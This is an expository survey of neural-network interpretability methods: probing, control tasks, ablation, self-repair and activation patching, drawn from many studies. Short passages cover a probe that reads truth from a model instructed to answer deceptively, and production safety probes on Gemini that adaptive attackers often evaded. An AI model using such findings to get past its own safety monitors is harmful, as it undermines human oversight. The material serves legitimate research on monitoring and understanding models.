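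A probe's score needs to be compared with a baseline. A probe for named entities (names of people, places and organisations) on the language model BERT scores 93.5%, but always guessing the most common label would score 86.1%.

A probe can score far above the baseline by using information other than the property it is named for. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) looked for signs that language models represent paths they decide not to take. In one analysis, the probe could have identified the chosen path from the activations and then worked out the target by elimination. Sion then built pairs of worlds in which the unchosen path differed but the choice and the internal vectors marking the candidate paths stayed the same. On these pairs, the probe was 52.1% accurate, which was not significantly better than chance.

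A property can also be easy to decode while accounting for very little of what a layer contains. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that probes could recover speech sounds from the top layers of a model tuned to identify speakers, but that these sounds contributed almost nothing to reconstructing the layers' activations from known properties. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, add that linear probes are also accurate on a large enough set of random features. Neither result shows whether the network uses the property, since a small part of an activation can have a large effect.

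Low scores are ambiguous too, because a component may hold information in a form the probe can't read. The first section described two units holding s × c and c, which together determine the shape although no linear probe could read it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites work on real models in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes, in several languages. Sion likewise does not conclude from the 52.1% that the models had no representation of the other path.

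### Control tasks

A more powerful probe can read more formats, but it can also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, using 45 tags. They made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might have tag 17 wherever it appeared. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

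Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives their results in per cent for a linear probe and two probes that each have a hidden layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

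All three probes predict the real tags equally well, but the largest learns meaningless tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is little evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps the probe predict both real and meaningless tags.

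Pimentel and colleagues argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that random tags make a poor comparison. In real English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas in a control task it always has the same tag. The best way to solve the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which is not what reading grammar requires. They also disagree about which probe to use, and recommend the most complex one available because it gives the best estimate of how much information is there, as Belinkov recounts in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). The two sides are measuring different things. A complex probe can show whether a layer contains a property at all, and a simple one can show whether the property is easy to extract.

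Researchers still use control tasks, which they design to test for the shortcut they suspect a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer if copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

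Control tasks protect against attributing to the network what the probe itself has learned, but they can't show that the network uses the information. For example, the colour probe on the toy network has memorised nothing, yet the network ignores colour.

### Properties the task does not need

A selective probe would be good evidence of use if networks kept only the information their task requires. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether they do by making a property useless during training. Their networks read two sentences and judged whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one set of networks only on examples in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help to distinguish the three answers. They trained a comparison set on the same number of ordinary examples.

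Ravichander and colleagues then tested whether probes could read the tense of new sentences, half of them past and half present. On one type of network, the probes scored 82.8% when the network had been trained only on past-tense sentences and 82.9% after ordinary training. The results were similar when probes read whether the subject or the object was singular or plural. The test sentences did not reuse the telltale words from the probes' training, so memorised words can't explain the scores.

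Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which an earlier program had learned from a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same type of network from random vectors instead, the tense probe's accuracy fell to about 63%. This was still above the 50% expected by chance, and it was again nearly the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

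They found the same in a fully controlled artificial task. The network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, a or b, and the experimenters inserted a c after the first letter in half of the strings, chosen at random. A probe detected the c with accuracy well above chance, although the c was irrelevant to the task. The probe was less accurate on smaller networks. This suggests that a network with spare capacity passes irrelevant information along because nothing in training removes it, much as the colour unit h2 remains in the network with a weight of zero to the output.

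### Removing what the probe reads

Ravichander and colleagues showed that a network can encode a property it did not need for its task, but they did not test whether a given network uses a given property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) by deleting the information a probe had found and checking whether the model's predictions got worse.

Suppose a probe reads a property along a single direction w, scaled to length 1. The experimenter can remove it by replacing the activations h with

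h′ = h − (w·h)w.

Now w·h′ is zero for every input, so the probe can no longer detect the property. A new probe may still find it along another direction. For example, if the first shape probe on the toy network read only h1, the next would find the shape in h3. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure until a new linear probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. For comparison, they also remove the same number of random directions.

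They applied this to BERT's last layer, from which the model predicts words. In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and it was correct 94% of the time. The table shows how accurately a probe read each of six properties before it was removed, and how accurately BERT predicted words afterwards, both in per cent.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words right after removing the property | Words right after removing random directions |
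|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing information about the property that was hardest for probes to read did the most damage. Removing information about the beginnings and ends of phrases made no difference, although probes read it well. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage, but six cases are too few to rule out a relation in general. The result for phrase boundaries still shows that high probe accuracy does not guarantee that the network uses the information at the point where the probe reads it.

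Phrase boundaries may still have mattered earlier in BERT, as Elazar and colleagues point out. The result also depends somewhat on the task. When the experimenters hid the words and BERT had to guess them from context, removing information about phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point, slightly more than removing random directions did.

The large falls at the top of the table are less reliable than they look. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the first three removals. With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones in two of the three cases. With a more precise method, removing grammatical relations lowered BERT's accuracy only to 79%, while random removal left it at 94%. BERT does seem to use grammatical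 relations, but removing them has a much smaller effect than the first results suggested.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, chose a task where, unlike with BERT, it is known in advance what the network needs. They trained small transformers on nested brackets such as ([{}]), with at least 20 kinds of bracket. To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the most recent one that is still open. Probes could also recover how deeply the brackets were nested and how far apart two of them were in the nesting structure.

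Removing the directions for depth, or the few main directions for distance, had almost no effect. Blocking attention from the closing position to the matching open bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection. The network may still use depth and distance, though. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the numbers that attention uses to match positions, they found that these directions help determine where the network attends, which the removal test did not reveal.

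### Counting objects

Probes can also miss information that the network uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both kinds of mismatch in a vision transformer that counts objects. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and gives each its own token. The network computes its answer from an additional token, called CLS, which belongs to no patch. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer network on images of one to ten black squares and rectangles until it counted perfectly. They then compared linear probes with activation patching, which copies a token's activation from the run on one image into the run on another.

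In one pair of images, the first showed a square and a rectangle, and the second showed the same square alone. Copying the rectangle's token from the first image into the empty place in the second changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only in the early layers. In the middle layers, copying the square's token had the same effect, even though the square was in both images. The square's token must therefore have contained information about the rest of the image. Yet probes on object tokens recovered the count only weakly in these layers.

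In the final layers the pattern reversed. Probes read the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying the tokens no longer changed the answer. By the middle layers, probes also read the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy, but copying that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

Huang and Chang's tentative explanation is that in the middle layers, attention is still adding information from the object tokens to the CLS token, so a change to an object token affects the answer, while a change to the CLS token gets overwritten. By the final layers, they suggest, attention has finished collecting this information, so a count in an object token can no longer affect the output.

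The probes may have done badly on the middle-layer object tokens because these tokens do not contain an exact count. When Huang and Chang copied a rectangle's token from an image with three objects into an image with one, the answer rose to 2 and never to 3, which suggests that the token raises the count without specifying it. The probe's limits may also have contributed, since it could use only weighted sums and had about 750 images to learn from. However, the same kind of probe succeeded in the final layers with the same number of images. Huang and Chang found the same general patterns in 20 pairs of images, all with a single network.

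### A probe for truth

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that uses the internal activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to distinguish true statements from false ones. They told the model to answer deceptively and asked it to label statements about cities, inventors, chemical elements and similar subjects as "True" or "False". At layer 20, the probe gave a true statement a higher score than a false one 98% of the time.

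To see what the probe was reading, they used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into 16,384 features. If feature i has direction dᵢ and activation fᵢ, the probe's reading is approximately

w·h ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + …

One ranking ordered the features by the size of w·dᵢ, the weight the probe gives each feature. The other ordered them by the sensitivity of the model's output, meaning how much the balance between "True" and "False" would shift if the feature's activation changed slightly. The top 100 features of the two rankings had only 12 in common. This is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but 88 of the probe's top 100 features were still missing from the top 100 for output sensitivity.

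They then ablated three groups of features. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the answer on 13% of the statements, and removing 54 of them changed it on 27%. Removing a matching group from the probe's list alone changed the answer on 6%, and removing random features changed it on 1%. The probe-only features mainly affected the probe's own reading, shifting it about five times as much as the shared features did.

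In one run of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and the share of correct answers fell, so the changes do not mean that the model stopped lying. The shared features seem to push the model towards saying "True", whether or not that is the right answer.

In another test by Tiwari and colleagues, removing the probe's whole direction changed 18% of the answers, so the model does depend on that direction. It was a mistake to judge the features by their weights alone, because a feature's contribution to the reading is its weight multiplied by its activation. A feature with a weight of 2 and an activation of 0.01 adds only 0.02, while one with a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 3 adds 1.5. Removing 16 features chosen by their contribution to the reading changed 17.6% of the answers, nearly as many as removing the whole direction. Ranking features only by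 how sensitive the output was to them worked no better than ranking them only by the probe's weights.

The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. A probe can find a direction that affects the output and still be a poor guide to which features along it are responsible. These figures also come from one model, one layer and one task, so the gap may well differ elsewhere. For example, *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could read a concept's broader category from all four language models it compared. Changing the directions involved had a fairly strong effect on the output of two Llama models, but often only a weak effect on Qwen3 14B's.

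### What probes are good for

A probe shows what information is available at some point in a network and how easily a simple model can extract it. Much of the criticism of probes concerns a further claim, that the network uses this information, but a probe can be useful without supporting that claim. For example, its results are valuable to someone who plans to train a second system on the network's activations. As Ravichander and colleagues note, it doesn't matter for this purpose how the information got there or whether the original network used it.

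A probe can also flag a dangerous request even if the model never acts on the direction the probe reads, just as a barometer helps to forecast storms without causing them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their results guided the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on its Gemini models. A probe costs very little because the model computes its activations anyway. Asking a second language model to check every request would cost over 10,000 times as much. In the best arrangement, the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model.

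A warning system that relies on such a correlation may fail when the inputs change. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short requests did poorly on long ones. A probe that averages its score over a whole text can miss a harmful passage among many harmless pages, so they designed one that uses the highest-scoring tokens instead. The new probe did better on long texts, but attackers who adapted to it still often got through. Testing on held-out examples like the training data would not have revealed either weakness.

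Experimenters also need probes to interpret interventions. Without one, they could mistake the constant unit h4 from the first section for a shape unit. In the counting network, patching alone would suggest that a middle-layer object token holds the count, since copying the token from another image changes the answer to that image's answer. The weak probe scores are one reason to think that the token carries something less exact than the count.

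Experiments that remove information depend on probes. Researchers can use a probe to help find the directions to delete, and they need a new one to check that the deletion worked, as Harding's test for use requires. In the BERT experiments by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, the more precise removal reduced the accuracy of probes for grammatical relations from 77% to 14%, close to the 11% expected from always guessing the most common relation.

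## Does removing a component show what it does?

The experiments on BERT deleted information about a property from a layer. Researchers can also remove, or ablate, a whole component, such as a neuron or an attention head, and measure how the output changes. The reasoning comes from the interventionist account of causes, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) applies to neural networks. On this account, X directly causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stayed fixed. But when researchers ablate a component, they have to choose a value to replace its activation, because later layers use that value as input. Those layers then recompute their own activations, so everything else does not stay fixed.

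### What to put in the component's place

Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with the activation from another input chosen at random.

Suppose a model judges whether statements are true. One component has an activation a of 6 for true statements and 4 for false ones. The rest of the network contributes r, which is 0.5 for true statements and −0.5 for false ones. The model answers "True" when the score

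a − 5 + r

is above zero, and half of the statements are true.

| Activation used | Score for a true statement | Score for a false statement | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (6 or 4) | 1.5 | −1.5 | 100% |
| Zero | −4.5 | −5.5 | 50% |
| Mean (5) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 100% |
| Resampled from a true statement (6) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Resampled from a false statement (4) | −0.5 | −1.5 | 50% |

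Mean ablation, zero ablation and resampling all lower the average margin in favour of the right answer from 1.5 to 0.5, but they suggest different conclusions about the component. After mean ablation, every answer is still right, so the component looks unnecessary. After zero ablation, the model gets half the answers wrong because it calls every statement false, so the component seems to matter only for true statements. Resampling also makes half the answers wrong, but it spreads the errors evenly over true and false statements.

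Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these methods on a common scale. They pair each statement with one that differs only in being false instead of true, or the reverse, and define the dose of an ablation as

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ.

Here v is the replacement activation, m is the midpoint between the component's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the original. A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false, and a dose of −1 swaps in the partner's activation. In the example, m is 5 and Δ is −2 for a true statement. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0, but zero ablation gives −5, far beyond a complete swap. For a false statement, zero ablation gives +5, which strengthens the signal the ablation was meant to remove. In the four language models Ahmad and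 colleagues studied, the dose varied from one pair of statements to the next, because it depends on activations the experimenter doesn't choose.

### What dissociations license

Lesion studies of the brain rely on comparing tasks, and studies of networks have adopted the same method. In a single dissociation, removing a component harms one task and spares another. Suppose a network names 95% of shapes and 95% of colours correctly, but only 60% of shapes and 94% of colours without component A. On these tests, naming shapes depends on A more than naming colours does. But A may have nothing to do with shape, because naming shapes may be the more fragile task, which any damage would harm first.

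A double dissociation rules this out. It requires another component, B, whose removal has the opposite effect, leaving the network able to name 94% of shapes but 60% of colours. Suppose that both removals only reduced some general capacity, and that each task gets worse as this capacity shrinks. The network is worse at shapes without A than without B, so removing A must have left less capacity. But it is worse at colours without B than without A, so removing B must have left less capacity. These can't both be true, so A and B must contribute different things.

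The argument does not show what either component contributes, or that it contributes nothing to other tasks. The expected pattern can also fail to appear. The 2025 study *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* found that language models did worse on tests of reasoning about beliefs after losing units chosen for general reasoning than after losing units chosen for reasoning about beliefs.

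### Strong responses and important units

Researchers often choose which units to remove by how strongly the units respond to something, such as faces. But a unit's effect also depends on what later layers do with its activation. In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues deleted units from image classifiers and found that a unit's selectivity, meaning how much more it responded to one class of image than to the others, was a poor guide to how much damage deleting it did. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites this result in warning against treating every interpretable unit as a mechanism.

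Matthew Leavitt and Morcos followed this up in 2020 by changing selectivity during training. They penalised networks whose units preferred particular classes, which greatly reduced selectivity with little or no loss of accuracy. In one network, accuracy improved. So a network can classify images well without strongly selective units, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has.

A similar problem arises when researchers use networks to model the brain. In *Representation with a capital 'R'*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle used two different weighted sums of activations from a late layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, to predict the average response of one person's fusiform face area. One sum could give any unit a positive or negative weight. The other could use only positive weights and had a penalty that favoured using few units. Both predicted the brain's responses to 1,000 new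 images about equally well.

For each sum, Prince and colleagues then removed the 1% of the layer's units with the largest weights and measured how much worse AlexNet became at recognising each of 1,000 categories. The two patterns of damage had a correlation of only 0.149. After the removal based on the sparse, positive sum, several of the worst-affected categories had pictures that contain faces, such as trombones and balance beams. After the other removal, the worst-affected categories included container ships and poles. Two sums that predict the face area equally well can therefore pick out units that do very different things in AlexNet. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, though, because a sum that spreads its weight over many units depends less on its top 1%, so removing those units tests it less thoroughly.

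Selectivity and importance can also coincide. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports that suppressing the 10% of units most selective for faces in a model's vision encoder impaired its recognition of faces, and that activating face-selective units biased the model towards seeing faces. Selectivity is a reasonable way to choose which units to test, but researchers still have to remove them to find out whether they matter.

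### Why an important component can seem to matter little

Removing h1 from the toy network changed no answer because h3 carried a copy of the same information. The effects of a removal are even harder to interpret in large language models, because later components change what they do afterward.

Researchers distinguish a component's direct effect from its total effect. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. The direct effect is what the component adds to a token's score through the residual stream, with all other components held fixed. The total effect is how much the score changes when the experimenter ablates the component and lets later layers recompute. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since later layers also lose the component's output as input.

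McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the opposite in most layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a player was known for, and ablated one attention layer at a time by resampling. In their examples, a later attention layer added more to the favoured token's score than it had before the ablation, which they named the Hydra effect. Late blocks of ordinary neurons, which normally lower that score, also lowered it less.

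In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score, so a layer that had contributed 1 point would seem to contribute only 0.3. The compensation was also quite regular. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in compensation. The model compensated even though its developers had trained it without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training. An earlier explanation was that dropout causes models to learn to keep backups.

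Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers across several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. It could be negligible on one token and larger than the head's original effect on another, in which case removing the head improved the prediction.

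Some of this repair comes from simple arithmetic. Before computing the scores, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so dividing by its size makes everything left in it count for more. If the size falls from S to S′, the score changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × (original score) + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect).

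Suppose the original score is 15, the removed head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that in many layers normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough figure. The type of ablation also matters. For one head they examined, on the tokens where it contributed most, the stream shrank every time under zero ablation but on about 91% of tokens under resampling.

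### Backups or counterweights?

Rushing and Nanda use the term "anti-erasure" for repair that happens because a later component stops cancelling part of an earlier one's effect, without any spare part switching on. Suppose one component adds x to a token's score and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first component also removes the reason for the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x.

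Ahmad and colleagues argue that counterweights of this kind explain self-repair in general. In each of their four models, they found one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict on a statement. They then varied the dose applied to these neurons and measured how much a later component contributed to the verdict. The contribution was close to a straight line:

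contribution = c + γλ,

where c and γ are constants for that component. If c is 0 and γ is −0.4, the component contributes −0.4 in the intact model, where λ is 1, and nothing once the signal is gone and λ is 0. An experimenter who only compared these two states would see a rise of 0.4 and might take the component for a backup. A true backup that switched on after a certain amount of damage would produce a bend in the line instead.

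Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components, of which 52 counteracted the main neurons and 16 reinforced them. Lines fitted to the results at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well. But the proportions may not carry over to other tasks, because the researchers used a single kind of question and chose components whose weights favoured or suppressed words to do with truth and falsity.

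Opposition of this kind is common in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote to the residual stream. When they made a layer's contribution stronger or weaker, the next layer's correction changed accordingly. Removing a layer from such a model should therefore also weaken the next layer's correction. But GPT-2, one of the two families without this pattern, still shows self-repair, so corrections between neighbouring layers can't fully explain self-repair.

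Both processes may occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten attention heads that retrieve information, one after another, from the language model Pythia-410M. As more heads were removed, backup heads contributed more, while heads that had been suppressing the retrieved token almost stopped doing so. In a separate test, the experimenters cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads. The backup heads then changed little, so losing that direct input can't be what makes them respond.

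### Why a large effect may not reveal a function

Silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches immediately disrupts their singing. If researchers destroy the region permanently, the song deteriorates but later recovers. Hu and colleagues cite this case, from 2015 experiments by Otchy and colleagues, to show that a sudden intervention can disrupt the circuits downstream of its target as well as the target's own function. The recovery alone is ambiguous, since other regions might have learned to do the same job. But it does show that the birds can sing without the region, which the silencing experiment gave reason to doubt.

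Ablation suddenly silences a component of a trained network. The weights stay fixed, so later layers can't adapt to an input unlike any they received in training. Researchers could retrain the damaged network to see whether it recovers, but if it does, they would still have to work out whether it had relearned the function or never needed the component for it.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried lesion experiments on a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers, while it ran three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of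 the remaining 385 stopped one or two of them.

Removing some transistors stopped only one game, and different transistors stopped different games. This double dissociation correctly implies that the transistors contribute different things, but it doesn't make any of them the Donkey Kong transistor. Each transistor is part of a small circuit that does something simple, such as adding two binary digits, and a game that needs that circuit fails to start without it. Any other game that needs the circuit would fail too, so a transistor might seem specific to Donkey Kong only because the experimenters tried just three games. The label also doesn't help predict what would happen with a fourth game.

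The 1,560 transistors that stopped every game are no easier to interpret. Like the constant unit h4 in the toy network, they may be indispensable without carrying any information specific to the task. Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from the lesions if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation, such as one piece of arithmetic. For a language model, this means choosing tasks that differ in one step. If removing a component then hurts performance on only one of the tasks, that suggests the component is involved in the step that differs.

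### Removing components in groups

If two components can stand in for each other, removing both can reveal a dependence that removing only one would hide. Hu and colleagues describe such an experiment on mice that had to remember, during a delay, which movement to make. When researchers briefly silenced a planning area in one half of the brain, its activity soon returned to the pattern that predicted the movement. When they silenced the area in both halves, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the delay.

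Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give a similar example from GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. In the test sentences, two people go somewhere, one gives something away, and the model has to name the recipient. Three heads normally copy the right name to the output. Removing all three lowers the margin between the right and the wrong name by only 0.28, from 2.57. But removing them along with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added together.

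Experimenters can't test every group of heads, because even this small model has 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Gong and colleagues avoid this search by starting with heads they already know are important. They measure the effect of removing each remaining head, first from the intact model and then with the important heads gone, and rank the heads by how much the effect increases. This ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that looked only at the intact model. When they started with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage their removal does. However, the method can only find backups for heads that someone has already identified.

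### Choosing a fairer replacement

Optimal ablation, which Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson proposed in 2024, replaces the component's output with whichever constant leaves the network performing best on average. The component still can't carry information about the input, but this choice avoids some of the damage that an unsuitable constant would do.

Suppose a component's activation is 2 or −2 equally often, and later layers use only its square. The square is always 4, so it carries no information about the input. Zero ablation and mean ablation both change the square to 0, which may ruin the output. Optimal ablation uses the constant that minimizes the loss, here 2 or −2, and correctly shows no increase in loss. But when a component has an identical copy, removing one of the two will still seem harmless, because the best constant can't give a higher loss than zero or the mean.

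### Bayesian ablation

Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, consider every combination of units at once. Each combination is a mask m, a list showing which units the experimenter keeps and which they set to zero. If the network's accuracy with a mask is p, the method gives that mask a probability proportional to

p / (1 − p),

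so masks that leave the task intact are more likely. A unit's importance is 1 minus the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a mask drawn from this distribution keeps it. A unit that almost every successful mask keeps has an importance close to 1. So does a unit that almost every successful mask removes, because it interferes with the task. A unit that makes no difference appears in half of the masks and has an importance of 0.

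Suppose a network has two units that carry the same information, like h1 and h3 in the toy network, and a third that is irrelevant. Its accuracy is 95% with at least one of the two copies and 50% with neither. The three combinations that keep at least one copy each have a weight of 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the combination with neither has a weight of 1. A mask therefore keeps any given copy with probability 38/58, or about 66%, which gives the copy a small importance of about 0.07. The irrelevant unit has an importance of exactly 0, so the masks distinguish it from a copy, even though removing either unit alone would not reduce accuracy. The combinations are more informative, because masks remove both copies less than 2% of the time, compared with about 12% if the two choices were independent.

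Nam and colleagues removed units from a small network that predicts the features of 350 animals. Part of the network has 24 units that represent which of 36 kinds of feature to report. The correlation between a unit's activation and its importance was 0.66, but many highly active units had little importance. On average, knowing whether a mask kept or removed a given unit reduced uncertainty about the task by about 4%, while knowing the whole mask reduced it by about 83%.

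The main obstacle is the amount of computing required. With 24 units there are nearly 17 million masks, and testing them on all 36 tasks took almost 100 hours on a graphics processor. Nam and colleagues also trained a second network to propose masks, which matched the exact result with small errors and used about 1% of the computing. They have not shown that this works for large models, and they warn that the approximation becomes much harder as the number of units grows. The method also relies on zero ablation. This is less of a concern in their network, whose units range between 0 and 1, than in a model where zero may be far from a component's usual activation.

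### Checking what an ablation removed

Harding's test for use requires an intervention to remove the target information and leave everything else alone. Marc Canby and colleagues (2025) turn these two conditions into scores, called completeness and selectivity, where selectivity now describes the intervention and not a unit's response. They measure both with probes and combine them in a harmonic mean:

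reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity).

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so the lower score gets more weight. An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 has a reliability of about 0.64, while an ordinary average would give 0.7. Canby and colleagues found a trade-off between completeness and selectivity in every method they compared. Interventions that changed the target property more thoroughly also tended to disturb other properties more.

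## Does behaviour follow when a component's content is changed?

Damage is often hard to interpret. Deleting both shape units from the toy network produced a tie, but so could many other kinds of damage. A researcher who thinks the units represent shape can test a more specific prediction. If the researcher shows the network a square but sets the units to the values they have for a circle, the network should answer "circle". If it does, later processing has used the new values as information about shape.

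### Copying an activation from one run to another

Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, makes such a change even if nobody knows how the component encodes its information. The researcher copies the component's activation from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with two prompts about landmarks:

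1. Run the model on the source input, "The Louvre is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on the base input, "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
3. Let the later layers finish the computation as usual.
4. Check how the scores of "Paris" and "Rome" have changed.
5. Repeat for other components.

If later layers get the landmark's identity from this component, the score for "Paris" should rise and the score for "Rome" should fall.

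Ablating the component would be less informative than patching it. The score of "Rome" might fall because the component carries the landmark, the language of the text, or the fact that the sentence is about a location. The two prompts have the same language and are both about a location, so patching doesn't change that information. Patching also avoids the misleading result that deletion gave for the constant unit h4 in the first section. Deleting h4 wiped out every answer, but copying its value from one input to another changes nothing, because it is always 1.

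The choice of source prompt determines which components the experiment can identify. Copying from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate components that carry the language, and copying between "in the city of" and "in the country of" would locate those that select which fact about the Colosseum the model recalls. Neither pair would reveal a component that does the same thing for both prompts, however important it is.

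A patched activation is a value that the component takes on some real input, whereas the zero used in zero ablation may not be. The combination of activations may still be unusual. For example, the patched component may have its value for a prompt about the Louvre while its neighbours have theirs for a prompt about the Colosseum.

### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Researchers often patch between a clean prompt, on which the model shows some behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. They can try to restore the behaviour by copying clean activations into the corrupted run, or to break it by copying corrupted activations into the clean run.

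Breaking a component and restoring it can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit in a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present at that position. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Breaking either the head or the neuron stops the model from answering "Prize". Restoring the head in the corrupted run doesn't bring the answer back, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron does, because its saved activation already reflects both words.

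The head looks unimportant in one experiment and essential in the other. The two results swap when two components can stand in for each other, as backup heads do. The table shows both cases for components A and B.

| What the behaviour needs | Restore A alone | Break A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | No effect | Behaviour lost |
| Either A or B | Behaviour restored | No effect |

Restoring a component therefore shows that it is sufficient when the rest of the run is corrupted, and breaking it shows that it is necessary when the rest is clean. The neuron's result also shows why restoring tends to favour late components. A late activation contains the results of everything before it, so restoring it can bring back a behaviour that depends on many earlier steps.

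### Predicting the exact answer

When a swap changes a model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", the model could still have computed that answer in many ways. Arithmetic allows more specific predictions, because different ways of computing the same sum give different answers after a swap.

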